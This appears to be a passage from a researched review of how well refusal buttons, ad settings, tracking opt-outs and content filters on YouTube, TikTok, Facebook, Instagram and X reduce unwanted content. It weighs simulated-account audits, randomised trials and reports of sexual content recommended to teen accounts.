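With "Don't recommend channel", at most 2% of recommendations came from refused channels after 40 rounds. YouTube's help page describes the button only as a signal, but in this test it worked almost like a filter for those channels. It was much less effective against the topic, since between 16% and 24% of recommendations still came from other channels on the same subject. "Not interested" removed the refused channels completely and most of the similar ones, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to avoid a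 whole subject.

Deleting the viewing history worked well for three topics but badly for antitheism. Each account had watched 40 videos and then deleted one at a time, 40 times, so YouTube must have had little history left to infer an interest from. Antitheism still filled 24% of the homepage, about twice its share before the accounts had watched anything. YouTube may have kept some of what it had inferred from the deleted videos, but with only five accounts, the result could also be due to chance.

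None of the strategies had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. For accounts that pressed "Not interested" on antitheism, 40% of these recommendations were about antitheism before the presses and 48% afterwards. But the video playing was also about the refused topic. Even before the accounts had watched anything else, 41% of the recommendations beside a video from the political left were also from the political left. Liu and colleagues conclude that these recommendations probably depend more on what is playing than on earlier refusals.

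Recommending a refused topic beside a video about that topic is hard to call an override, because someone who opens the video can reasonably expect related ones. But it means the refusal has little effect outside the homepage. A person who has pressed "Not interested" on a subject 40 times will still see it in the sidebar after following a friend's link to a video about it.

Liu and colleagues counted the final recommendations right after the last removal, and a whole run took less than six hours on average, so they would have missed an interest that came back the next day. Mozilla's trial, which found that "Don't recommend channel" worked better than "Not interested", used real people who refused videos on any subject and kept watching what they liked. The YouTube figures come from the 2022 system, and the company may have strengthened or weakened the button since.

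### What scripted accounts cannot show

The simulated accounts rejected videos far more often than people do. On TikTok, they pressed "Not interested" on every video they identified as being on the topic, which was about one video in 20 in the preliminary test. Most Kuaishou users who flagged any videos flagged at most one in a thousand. Neither experiment tested what happens when someone presses "Not interested" once and waits for the topic to disappear.

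The simulated accounts also had short histories. A copied TikTok account had a history of 200 videos, while the median user in the Kuaishou data watched thousands in a month. If a refusal has to outweigh everything a person has watched, ten presses of the button might have much less effect after two years of cooking videos. On the other hand, the accounts had no other interests, whereas a real person who drops cooking might start watching gardening videos, which could then fill the feed. The experiments may therefore have overstated or understated the button's effect for real users.

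A reduction can be statistically clear and still disappoint users. If betting videos fall from 89 in every 200 to 30, any test will detect the change, but someone recovering from a gambling addiction still sees 30 of them. Kaplan and colleagues similarly point out that the measured reductions and users' complaints that the button does nothing can both be accurate.

The findings may not last either. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat two earlier TikTok studies. The code for one was incomplete, and the link to the other's code was broken. They ran their own version in January and February 2025, and some of the main results had changed. The earlier researchers had found that following a creator affected the feed most, and that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference. In 2025, watching mattered most, and playing a video four times had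 a strong effect.

TikTok may have changed its system since the earlier work, but Mosnar and colleagues also found flaws in that work, such as accounts that watched the videos they were meant to like for less time than the others. The results also depended on how similarity was measured. Location seemed to have a very large effect when they compared accounts in different countries by exact hashtag overlap, but a much smaller one when they counted any two videos with one similar hashtag as alike.

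Simulated accounts can fail without anyone noticing. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers gave up there. When they requested the data TikTok held on the accounts, the watch histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. A researcher who tested a button on the website might conclude that TikTok ignores it, when TikTok may never have recorded the click.

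These problems don't affect the two refusal tests equally. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, and the presses clearly reached TikTok, since they changed the feed. Both experiments ran the compared accounts at the same time, so a change in what people were posting would have affected them all alike. Counting videos on a topic is also a more direct measure than comparing hashtags. The ranking of the methods is therefore fairly reliable for the time of each test, but the percentages could be out of date within months, as the weights on X were.

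### Instagram, YouTube Shorts and X

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a refusal button on Instagram, YouTube Shorts or X in 2025 or 2026.

For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), researchers used test accounts for teenagers, parents and hostile adults to try 47 of the safety tools that Meta lists for Instagram. They rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available, and only eight as working without limitations. The "not interested" feature did not work effectively, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. Meta replied that Fairplay's report misrepresented how its tools work.

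The researchers set up a situation and check whether the protection works, which suits a tool meant to block something completely. The "Not interested" button is only meant to reduce how often something appears, so a test of it needs a baseline, such as a matching account that never used the button.

A larger audit in 2026 has the same limit. Researchers tested 86 child-safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found 51 of them "broken, buried, or missing", according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*. A feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically find it, so a refusal button hidden behind a long press could fail even if it removed most posts on a topic. The companies disputed most of the findings, according to Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*.

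Other recent work measures how quickly a feed picks up an interest rather than how well it drops one. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, the journalist Harrison Dupré (2026) used a new account to search for neutral terms such as "synagogue" and "rabbi", and looked at some of the results without liking or following anything. It took 20 minutes for antisemitic conspiracy theories to appear in the home feed. This was a single account run by hand, but it shows that a feed can start showing unwanted content after very little activity. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) examines how recommendations drift away from the video a viewer starts with, but does not test how the feed responds when a viewer refuses content.

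In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built software that learns by trial and error which actions steer a TikTok feed towards a chosen topic. In one experiment, the steered feed showed twice as much negative content about mental health as a control. They suggest that regulators could use the software to test whether skipping videos is enough to avoid harmful content. If it were rewarded instead for removing a topic from the feed, it could also measure how many refusals that takes.

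*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes simulated users on X that read each post and decide how to react based on an assigned personality. They can follow the author, like the post, read the replies or ignore it. They are instructed to ignore posts that do not interest them, and the "not interested" button is not among their options. If it were added, researchers could use the same software to test whether X gives the button enough weight to keep a refused topic out of a feed.

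## Randomised trials with real users: YouTube recommendations and Facebook ads

Simulated accounts reveal little about people who press a button occasionally and otherwise use a service as usual. Two trials have randomly assigned real users to groups to test how well refusals work. On YouTube, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of recommendations resembling a refused video, while "Not interested" prevented only 11%. On Facebook, people who asked to see less of an ad topic seem to have received about a third fewer ads on it than they otherwise would have, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

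### What each YouTube button prevented

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran the YouTube trial from December 2021 to June 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations, and were randomly assigned to six groups. The button looked the same in the five groups that had it. In four of them, it sent YouTube a different refusal for each group: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's watch history. In the fifth, which served as the baseline, it sent nothing. The sixth group had no extra button.

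Of the 22,722 volunteers whose data Mozilla analysed, 6,147 rejected at least one video. They rejected 30,314 in all, or about five each. Mozilla then paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If the two were too similar, the pair counted as a bad recommendation. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs by hand, with these results:

| What pressing the button sent | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share prevented |
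|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Removal from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The shares of recommendations prevented come from Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*. The rates come from Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?*, which wrongly presents them as percentages of participants.

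The 39% baseline overstates how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones people had refused. Mozilla was also using the judgements to train software to recognise similar videos, so for most of the work it chose pairs with a wide range of predicted similarity. This made similar pairs far more common in the sample than on YouTube. Mozilla then used the software to assess all 163 million pairs and estimated a baseline of about 2.3% of recommendations, according to its report *Meager and inadequate*.

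The choice of pairs also affects the estimated share of similar videos that each button prevented. In the baseline group, the judged sample had 39 similar pairs for every 61 dissimilar ones, while the full data had 23 for every 977. The ratio of similar to dissimilar pairs was therefore about 27 times as high in the sample. If the same was true of the other groups, "Don't recommend channel" reduced similar videos from 23 to about 10 in every 1,000 recommendations, and "Not interested" reduced them to about 19. These reductions, about 55% and 16%, are somewhat better than the published figures. But the average volunteer received about 25,000 recommendations during the trial, so even at 10 in 1,000, someone who refused a video early on could still receive about 250 similar ones.

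These estimates are rough, partly because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The assistants judged 22% of all their pairs to be bad, yet no group had a rate below 22%. The rates in the table probably come from only some of the pairs.

Mozilla found no significant change in how well the buttons worked when it compared recommendations made within a week of a refusal, within four weeks, and later. Videos similar to the refused ones became rarer over time in every group, including the baseline group, perhaps because YouTube gives less weight to old interests.

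For "Don't recommend channel", Mozilla also checked whether the refused channel came back. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the baseline group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button sent the channel refusal. The rate was about the same in the first week. Mozilla could not rule out that some of these people had searched for the channel and watched it again, but thought this unlikely to explain every case. If YouTube recommended a refused channel again when the user had not gone back to it, it overrode the refusal.

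### YouTube's reply

According to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, YouTube said that viewers can block a video or a channel, but that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. The company also said that Mozilla had not taken into account how YouTube's systems work.

This is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. If YouTube never offered to remove a topic, it breaks no promise by recommending a similar video from another channel. The answer is weaker for channels, because YouTube says people can block them and some refused channels still appeared. Liu and colleagues share the worry about echo chambers, although they want YouTube to make its buttons better known. That worry applies to political views, but hardly to horror clips or footage of dead soldiers, which are among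 Mozilla's examples of what YouTube recommended after a refusal.

Mozilla's findings also warrant caution because its Firefox browser competes with Google's Chrome, and because people who install software to report bad recommendations may not be typical users.

### Why the two YouTube studies disagree

Mozilla's ranking of the buttons is almost the reverse of Liu and colleagues'. In their tests with simulated accounts, "Not interested" removed 88% of an unwanted topic from the homepage and "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%.

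Part of the difference in size comes from where the researchers counted recommendations. The 88% covers only the homepage, while Mozilla's main figures also include recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla found the buttons slightly less effective there, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect. If the two places count equally in the simulated accounts' results, "Not interested" cuts the topic's average share from 29% to 17%, a reduction of 41%. The same calculation gives a 28% reduction for "Don't recommend channel". This narrows the gap between the studies, but they still rank the two buttons in opposite order.

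The number of presses probably explains much of the rest. A simulated account could refuse the same topic up to 40 times, while the volunteers averaged about five refusals, possibly on five different subjects. If each press of "Not interested" removed 5% of what remained of a topic, two presses would remove about 10% and 40 would remove 87%. "Don't recommend channel" has most of its effect on a channel at the first press, so it has an advantage when people refuse only once or twice.

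The studies also measured different things. Mozilla's assistants judged whether two videos were similar, and videos from the same channel often are, which favours a button that removes the channel. But only 0.4% of baseline recommendations came from the refused channel, while 2.3% were similar to the refused video, so removing the channel could have prevented at most about a sixth of the similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" was also the most effective button when Mozilla looked only at videos from other channels. Mozilla suggests that YouTube may treat it as a stronger sign of dislike in general.

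Finally, the simulated accounts that pressed these buttons watched nothing else while they were removing the topic, whereas the volunteers used YouTube as usual, and some may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected. Someone who rejects one horror clip may still enjoy others, so some of the "bad" recommendations may have been welcome. Volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons, even in the baseline group, which would have made the extension's button look less effective than it was.

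The two results are compatible because repeatedly refusing a topic can clear most of it from the homepage, even if users should expect little from pressing "Not interested" once. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, people who had used "Don't recommend channel" rated its effectiveness at 4.1 out of 5 on average, while people who had used "Not interested" rated that button 3.4. One would expect these ratings if most respondents had pressed the buttons only a few times. Researchers could test this explanation by giving matched accounts one, five or 40 refusals of the same topic.

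### A button that is easier to reach

Mozilla also used its extension to test whether inconvenience explains why people refuse so rarely. Its button took one click, while YouTube's own controls take at least two. People who saw the button gave negative feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who did not. Individuals varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was clearly significant.

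Excluding people based on how often they pressed can distort a comparison. Here it probably understates the effect, because an easier button pushes more people over the limit. People who saw the button watched no fewer YouTube videos, despite the extra refusals.

Both rates are far higher than those on Kuaishou. Mozilla's count includes dislikes, and its volunteers had joined a project about unwanted recommendations. The rates therefore probably do not apply more widely, though the doubling may.

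### "See less" on Facebook ads

Castleman and Korolova ran their trial in early 2024 on two ad topics, parenting and body weight control. Facebook promised users who marked "See less" on a topic that they would soon get fewer ads about it. The researchers recruited 110 people with young children and 91 who had dieted and were interested in fitness. The 201 participants shared ads from their Facebook feeds in three rounds about a week apart. Each shared up to eight ads in the first round and up to seven in each of the others, and together they shared 3,868.

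At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of the participants to mark "See less" on their assigned topic. In the end, 46 people did so for parenting and 28 for body weight. The researchers scored each ad 1 if it was about the topic, 0.5 if it was somewhat related and 0 if it was unrelated. The average scores can be read as proportions, so 0.130 means 13% of ads:

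| Round | Parenting, no refusal | Parenting, "See less" | Body weight, no refusal | Body weight, "See less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Just after | 0.123 | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| A week later | 0.191 | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.114 |

After a week, body weight ads had tripled among people who had asked to see less of them. But they had risen even more among those who had not asked. The effect of the setting is the difference between the two changes:

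parenting: (0.139 − 0.163) − (0.191 − 0.130) = −0.085

body weight: (0.114 − 0.038) − (0.161 − 0.029) = −0.056

If parenting ads had risen as much in the "See less" group as in the other group, they would have reached 0.224. They reached 0.139, 38% lower. The same calculation for body-weight ads gives a 33% reduction. Both estimates suggest that Facebook kept its promise to show fewer of these ads.

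Neither result is statistically significant at the 10% threshold Castleman and Korolova had set. When they compared the changes in the two groups, the p-value was 0.229 for parenting and 0.129 for body weight. If the setting had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 23% and 13% of the time.

They describe the results as evidence that the setting is ineffective, which overstates what the trial shows. Each person shared only seven ads in the last round, so a reduction of 0.085 amounts to just over half an ad per person. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect of that size. The trial shows that the setting did not remove the topics, which Facebook had not promised to do, but leaves open whether people got fewer ads on those topics.

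The trial was also a demanding test. In the first round, 79 of the 91 people in the body weight group saw no ads on their topic, and neither did 62 of the 110 parents. Because a setting cannot reduce ads that someone is not getting, the researchers asked these people to visit the websites of advertisers such as Noom, a weight-loss service, and Pampers, after checking that the sites used Meta's tracking code. These visits probably explain much of the rise in body weight ads in both groups.

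As a result, many participants were sending Facebook new evidence of interest around the time they refused the topic, much like the TikTok accounts that resumed watching. Castleman and Korolova argue that such visits should not weaken the setting. That seems right for a single visit, since a person can look up a gym without wanting weight-loss ads.

The visits may also have hidden part of the effect. During the last round, the researchers again asked people who still had no related ads to visit the sites. If "See less" was working, more people in the "See less" group would have been asked again, and their visits could have brought the ads back before they shared their last batch.

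The "See less" setting may have worked less well on parenting ads for women aged 25 to 45 than for everyone else. Among people who used it, the share of parenting ads rose from 0.155 to 0.183 for these women, while it fell from 0.187 to 0.041 for everyone else. The p-value for this difference was 0.021, or 0.085 after correcting for multiple tests. Facebook may have kept showing these ads to women whose age made them likely to be new mothers. But this comparison covers only people who used the setting, and parenting ads may have been rising for young women anyway. The researchers found no such difference for body-weight ads.

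Nobody appears to have repeated the trial in 2025 or 2026. A larger trial that collected hundreds of ads from each person could settle whether the reduction is real.

### How an ad can get past the setting

Castleman and Korolova suspect that the setting often fails when an advertiser lets Meta's Advantage+ tool choose the audience, because the advertiser then doesn't have to name any interest. To look for signs of this, they collected the explanations Facebook gives under "Why am I seeing this ad?", which should list any interest the advertiser targeted. Most of the 222 related ads in the last round had only generic explanations, such as the person's age and country. The explanations were also generic for 67% of ads for local businesses and events, even though these ads are useful only to people in one area. Users can't learn from such explanations which setting to change.

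These findings fit the hypothesis, but an advertiser's deliberate choice to target every adult in the country would lead to the same explanation, and Facebook doesn't say which ads used Advantage+. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by buying ads on a refused topic, targeting some by interest and leaving others to Advantage+. They would then count how many of each reach people who marked "See less".

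If the hypothesis is right, an effective refusal has to apply to ad delivery as well as targeting. For example, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) proposes letting users stop Meta from choosing housing, job and credit ads by predicted relevance.

### A refused interest that came back

Facebook could deliver ads on a refused subject before Advantage+ existed. In 2021 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied the ads shown to a young mother it calls Joanna. One of her parents had died of cancer, and ads about illness distressed her. The group analysed more than 2,000 ads over two months, and about one in five concerned health, according to EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021). Many were appeals for seriously ill children. Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology" and "genetic disorder".

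When Joanna disabled these interests, ads that targeted them stopped. But Facebook inferred new ones, such as "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". The researcher Sapiezynski, in *Individual and Societal Effects of Ad Delivery Algorithms*, gives the share of her ads that were about parenting, adult health or infant health:

| When | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| At the start | 38% |
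| One week after she disabled the interests | 22% |
| One month after | 35% |

The share fell by 42% in the first week, but after a month it was only 8% below where it started. A one-week test would have made the setting look fairly effective. When Joanna asked to see fewer ads about parenting, they also became rarer at first and then returned, along with new interests called "Parenting" and "Childcare". Facebook lacked suppression, which means keeping an inferred interest out of recommendations after the user has removed it.

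Sapiezynski also shows how the explanation for a leukaemia appeal changed. It first listed interests in leukaemia and neoplasm, a medical term for a tumour, but later listed only that the viewer was a woman in Poland. The appeal still reached Joanna, but she had no interest left to remove. Castleman and Korolova described something similar three years earlier.

The study had only one user and no baseline, so it cannot show how much of the return was due to Facebook. Advertisers may have run more health campaigns that month, or Joanna may have read more about illness. But new labels for the same subject can only have come from Facebook's inferences, so the study is good evidence of how a removed interest can return.

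The foundation ran a second case study in June and July 2023, on posts that Facebook marks as "suggested for you". The user, again called Joanna, had an anxiety disorder related to health. Of more than 2,500 suggested posts, 1,416 concerned death or illness, about 27 a day, according to Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023). One of these posts was about a young man who collapsed on the pavement and died.

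For a week she pressed "I don't want to see this" on every such post, then stopped and waited, but she noticed no improvement. At 27 posts a day, that would have been about 190 presses. On TikTok and YouTube, far fewer presses removed most videos on a topic from the feeds of simulated accounts.

Sapiezynski, who led the study, explains that her history still resembled that of people who engage with such posts, so Facebook kept predicting that she would too. A real person's years of activity may therefore outweigh a week of refusals, as a simulated account's short history cannot. He also argues that Facebook counts pressing the button as engagement. That is possible, but Facebook has not published its weights, and X lowers a post's score when it predicts that a user will press "not interested".

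The foundation concluded that the button changes nothing, but it did not publish what share the posts made up in the weeks before and after she used it. The posts might also have become more common if she had not pressed it. The evidence is weaker than for the 2021 ads, where the shares at different times are known.

### Whether opting out of tracking changes what advertisers do

In *Opted Out, Yet Tracked*, Liu, Iqbal and Saxena (2022) tested whether advertisers respect an opt-out from tracking by examining their bids for ad space. Counting ads on a topic cannot show this. Many websites auction their ad space while a page loads, and some of the bids are visible in the browser. Advertisers usually bid more for people they know something about, so higher bids after an opt-out suggest that they are still using the person's data.

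The researchers created 16 browser profiles in Germany and 16 in California. Each visited 50 popular websites on one subject, such as health, sports or shopping, to give advertisers evidence of an interest. A 17th profile in each place had no browsing history. The profiles then visited 352 websites that used one of four common consent tools, and either accepted or refused tracking. The researchers recorded the bids over eight return visits to each site.

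In most cases, refusing consent made no significant difference to advertisers' bids. On German visits to sites that used the consent tool Cookiebot, advertisers bid an average of 0.35 per thousand views for the health profile with consent refused and 0.34 with consent given. Refusing before the profile visited any health websites did not help either, so data collected before the refusal cannot fully explain the result. The clearest exception was the consent tool Didomi in California, where refusing changed the bids significantly. An opt-out page run by the advertising industry was no more effective overall.

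Bids are a noisy measure. In Germany, the Cookiebot profile with no history received average bids of 0.33 after refusing and 0.26 after accepting, although it had no interests to reveal. No profile with interests had a larger gap. Compared with the empty profile, the others received bids about 10% higher after refusing and 35% higher after accepting. Refusing may have reduced the use of data, or the difference may be due to chance.

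The data that companies exchanged through the browser provides more direct evidence. Advertisers often share the codes they use to recognise a browser, a practice called cookie syncing, so that they can combine what they know about its user. On the Cookiebot sites, this happened an average of 27 times per profile in Germany after accepting and less than once after refusing. In California, it happened about 11 times either way. European law requires consent before such processing, while California law lets people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data.

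In Germany, refusing through Cookiebot stopped nearly all the data exchange that the researchers could see. Refusing was less effective with some other tools. PubMatic, one of the most active companies, synced 131 times after the profiles accepted through OneTrust and 101 times after they refused. Companies can also share data between their own servers, which researchers cannot see from a browser.

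A refusal can fail even when no advertiser decides to ignore it. A website may load tracking code before the consent tool can block it, or wrongly list an advertising cookie as essential. Other companies may deliberately get around the refusal, for instance by recognising a browser from its technical settings instead of a cookie. Researchers cannot tell from the bids which of these happened.

Even an opt-out that every advertiser respected would not cover all advertising. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes six simulated TikTok accounts, some registered as minors, that received 7,095 videos over ten days. The minors' accounts got fewer ads than the adults' accounts, but many of the ads they got were promotional videos that creators had not labelled, and these closely matched the accounts' interests. The study did not test an opt-out, but the feed recommends such videos like any other,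 so a setting that limits personalised ads would probably miss them.

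## Sexual and pornographic content shown to people who did not want it

Most tests for sexual content on social media have used accounts that pose as 13-year-olds. In 2024 Instagram recommended sexual videos to such accounts within minutes if they watched suggestive clips to the end. In 2025 TikTok suggested sexual searches to accounts with its Restricted Mode filter turned on. Separate evidence addresses whether ads carry sexual content and whether pornography sites infer people's sexual interests without consent.

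### What feeds recommend unasked

The Wall Street Journal's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Accounts for 13-Year-Olds, Tests Show* (2024) describes more than a dozen tests run over the seven months to June 2024. The newspaper ran some, and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, ran others with a similar method. Each test used a new Instagram account with a stated age of 13 that followed nobody, searched for nothing and liked nothing. The tester scrolled past comedy and stunts in Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, and watched only the mildly suggestive clips that Instagram had mixed in from the start. Instagram began showing creators of adult sexual content after as little as three minutes. In less than 20 minutes, promotions for such creators dominated the feeds.

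Meta called this "an artificial experiment". That is partly fair, since few teenagers skip everything except suggestive clips. But the same behaviour on TikTok and Snapchat did not fill new teen accounts' feeds with sexual content. On TikTok, adult accounts that watched suggestive videos got more of them, while teen accounts almost never did, even one that searched for and followed creators of sexual content. On Instagram, adult and teen accounts saw videos from such creators at similar rates. A TikTok engineer attributed the difference to stricter standards for young users and a greater willingness to block some harmless videos by mistake. So a company can use watch time to choose videos and still keep most sexual content away from a group of users, if it accepts that some harmless videos will be blocked too.

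Accounts that showed no preference saw far less. Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, created accounts aged 13 and 18 that watched every English-language video for about 20 seconds and did nothing else. Researchers then labelled the videos by hand. These are the shares they put under "sensitive and mature themes":

| Feed | Accounts aged 13 | Accounts aged 18 |
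|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| TikTok | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| YouTube Shorts | 5.0% | 2.3% |

The category also includes violence, accidents and cruelty to animals, so the share of sexual videos must have been lower. The researchers rated nearly all of these videos as low in severity. Each figure comes from only two accounts, and the YouTube accounts set up for 13-year-olds had the least restrictive parental settings.

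The contrast suggests that picking out suggestive clips fills a feed with sexual content, while simply opening the app does not. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of tests used different definitions and took place at different times.

Instagram can also recommend sexual videos to people who have not watched one. Fox Business' *Instagram's algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children* describes a 2023 test in which reporters set up adult accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other child or teenage influencers. Instagram recommended sexual videos of adults to these accounts, along with videos that sexualised children. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection got similar results in its own tests. Many adult men who followed the same influencers had also shown an interest in sexual content, and specialists thought that Instagram had applied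 that pattern to the new accounts. If so, a relative who follows a young gymnast for innocent reasons could be shown sexual videos because of other followers' interests.

Meta said these tests, too, produced a manufactured experience, and that it removed or demoted four million videos a month suspected of breaking its rules. The reporters told Meta about their results in August 2023. In mid-November, the Canadian centre said the recommendations were continuing.

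An internal Meta analysis from 2022 found that teenagers saw three times as many prohibited posts containing nudity as users over 30 did, according to The Wall Street Journal. The analysis suggested that building a separate recommender for teenagers would be the most effective remedy, but Meta did not pursue it. According to other company documents described by Fox Business, Meta broadly barred safety staff from changes that might measurably reduce the number of daily users. Under that rule, Meta could reject an effective filter because it made the app slightly less popular.

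### Why a pause counts as interest

Reels infers interests partly from which videos a person lingers on. Sexual images can hold someone's attention through arousal, surprise or disgust, so lingering on one doesn't necessarily mean the person was glad to see it. Suppose someone usually leaves a clip after four seconds, but stays on a sexual clip for ten before swiping away in annoyance. The system records that the person watched it two and a half times as long as usual.

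Refusing a video may also make people spend longer on it, as it seemed to on Kuaishou. Someone who looks for "Not interested" beneath a sexual video may therefore add viewing time that the system counts as evidence that they like it.

The effect of a single viewing on later recommendations depends on how unusual the content is. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommenders at the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporters in 2023 that niche content provides a much stronger signal than content of general interest. Suppose half of all users finish any given comedy clip, and those who have finished one are no more likely than others to finish the next. After a user finishes one, the estimated chance that they will finish another stays at 50%. Now suppose only 2% of users finish clips of a particular sexual kind, but half of those who finish one will finish another. After a user finishes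 one, the estimate rises from 2% to 50%, and a system that ranks by predicted watch time would rank similar clips much higher for that user.

The person may pause again on the next clip, which raises the estimate further. The same loop occurs with cooking or fitness videos, but people are more likely to look at sexual content against their own wishes, so what they watch may differ more from what they want. The test accounts watched suggestive clips to the end, which is stronger evidence of interest than a pause, so the tests do not show how short a pause is enough to change a feed.

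### How many people report seeing it

Test accounts can show what a feed can recommend, but not how many people see unwanted sexual content. In a 2021 Meta survey, nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images on the app that they did not want to see. Rozen (2026) reports this figure from a court filing that quotes a deposition of Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. Mosseri called surveys of this kind "notoriously problematic", and a Meta spokesperson said the survey covered people's experiences and was not a review of the posts.

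The survey was large and fairly careful. It went to almost 240,000 users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Slides made public through a lawsuit show that each person answered questions about five problems, chosen at random from a list of 22 (Meta, 2024). If the questions were spread evenly, about 54,000 people answered the one about nudity. Respondents could say they had seen such images in the past seven days, longer ago or never.

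The figures by age need care. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who worked on the survey programme, warns about this in notes to the US Senate. Béjar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, explains that some tables by age count only people who had reported at least one bad experience that week. In one such table, 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances. But only 54.1% of that age group had reported any bad experience, so the share of the whole group is about

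0.244 × 0.541 = 0.13, or 13%

It is unclear whether the figure for nudity in the court filing needs the same correction. If it does, the figure falls from nearly one in five to about one in ten.

The figure also doesn't measure what the feed recommends. Mosseri said in the deposition that most sexually explicit images arrived in private messages, and in the survey, 69% of unwanted sexual advances came through chat. A filter on recommendations could work perfectly without blocking any of these messages.

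Meta has usually preferred another measure, prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. A low prevalence can coexist with widespread exposure. In 2021 Meta put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%. Suppose prohibited nudity were equally rare on Instagram, and spread evenly. For a person who sees 500 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one prohibited image would be

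1 − (1 − 0.0005)^500 = 0.22, or 22%

Meta's claim that such content is rare can be accurate even when a fifth of its users accurately report seeing it in the last week. Prevalence also leaves out everything that Meta's rules allow, including suggestive clips that people may have declined to see. Béjar cites 2018 Facebook research in which users rated borderline content as just as harmful as content that broke the rules.

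Few users tell the company when they see something bad. In an email to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021, Béjar wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad experience in the past week, that 1% of these reported it, and that Meta took the content down in 2% of those cases. *Instagram Promised to Become Safer For Teens. Researchers Say It’s Not Working* (Alter, 2025) describes a survey by three advocacy groups in which 56% of teenage users said they did not report harmful content or unwanted messages because they were "used to it now". The groups' report also found that nearly 60% of users aged 13 to 15 had met unsafe content and unwanted messages within six months, but this figure does not separate sexual content from other kinds. Meta called the report "deeply subjective".

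### What the filters promise

Instagram introduced its Sensitive Content Control in July 2021. It lets users choose how much sensitive content appears in Explore, the page where Instagram suggests posts from accounts they don't follow. According to Fairplay, Meta later set the control to "Less" for all users under 16 and applied it to search, Reels and other recommendations. The stated aim was to make sensitive content "more difficult" to come across, which is weaker than a promise to exclude it. Since September 2024 Instagram has placed teenagers in Teen Accounts, which start on the strictest setting.

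A second promise, in Meta's guidelines, is that Instagram should not recommend sexually suggestive content to users of any age unless it comes from accounts they follow. An adult who has never opened the settings can therefore reasonably expect not to be shown such content from accounts they don't follow. In late 2025 Meta said it would also remove images and videos containing nudity or explicit sexual activity from what teenagers see, with possible exceptions for medical and educational content.

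TikTok's Restricted Mode is a setting that a user or parent can turn on. KTVZ reports that TikTok promises on its support page that the mode will limit how much users see of material that some people might find uncomfortable, such as sexually suggestive videos. TikTok also gives all teenagers a smaller pool of videos, whether or not the mode is on.

X allows pornography, which Instagram and TikTok ban. It added this permission to its rules in 2024, on condition that accounts label such posts. Users can choose to keep labelled images and videos behind a warning. The warning covers only labelled media, and the post can still appear in the feed.

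People explicitly refuse sexual content when they switch on Restricted Mode or, as adults, move Instagram's content control to a stricter setting. A default that the company chose is not a refusal by the user. When Instagram recommended sexual videos to new accounts for 13-year-olds, it broke its own promise about teenagers, but nobody had used those accounts to refuse sexual content.

### Tests of filters and buttons

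In April 2025, the campaign group Global Witness came across sexual search suggestions on children's accounts while researching something else on TikTok. It told TikTok, which said it had acted at once. The group tried again with four new accounts in late July and early August, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. Over both rounds, it used seven British accounts with a stated age of 13, on phones reset to factory settings, with Restricted Mode on.

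Newser reports that three of the seven accounts got sexual search suggestions as soon as the researchers used the search bar, and that the researchers reached pornography within a few clicks on all seven. TikTok replied that it had removed the videos that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. It also said that it has more than 50 safety features for teenagers and removes nine out of ten rule-breaking videos before anyone sees them.

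The researchers had to tap a suggestion to reach a video, so the test does not show that pornography appeared in the main feed. But TikTok made those suggestions to accounts that had turned on a filter against sexual content. A user could not reasonably expect such suggestions with the filter on, so this is an override even though the support page promises only to limit exposure.

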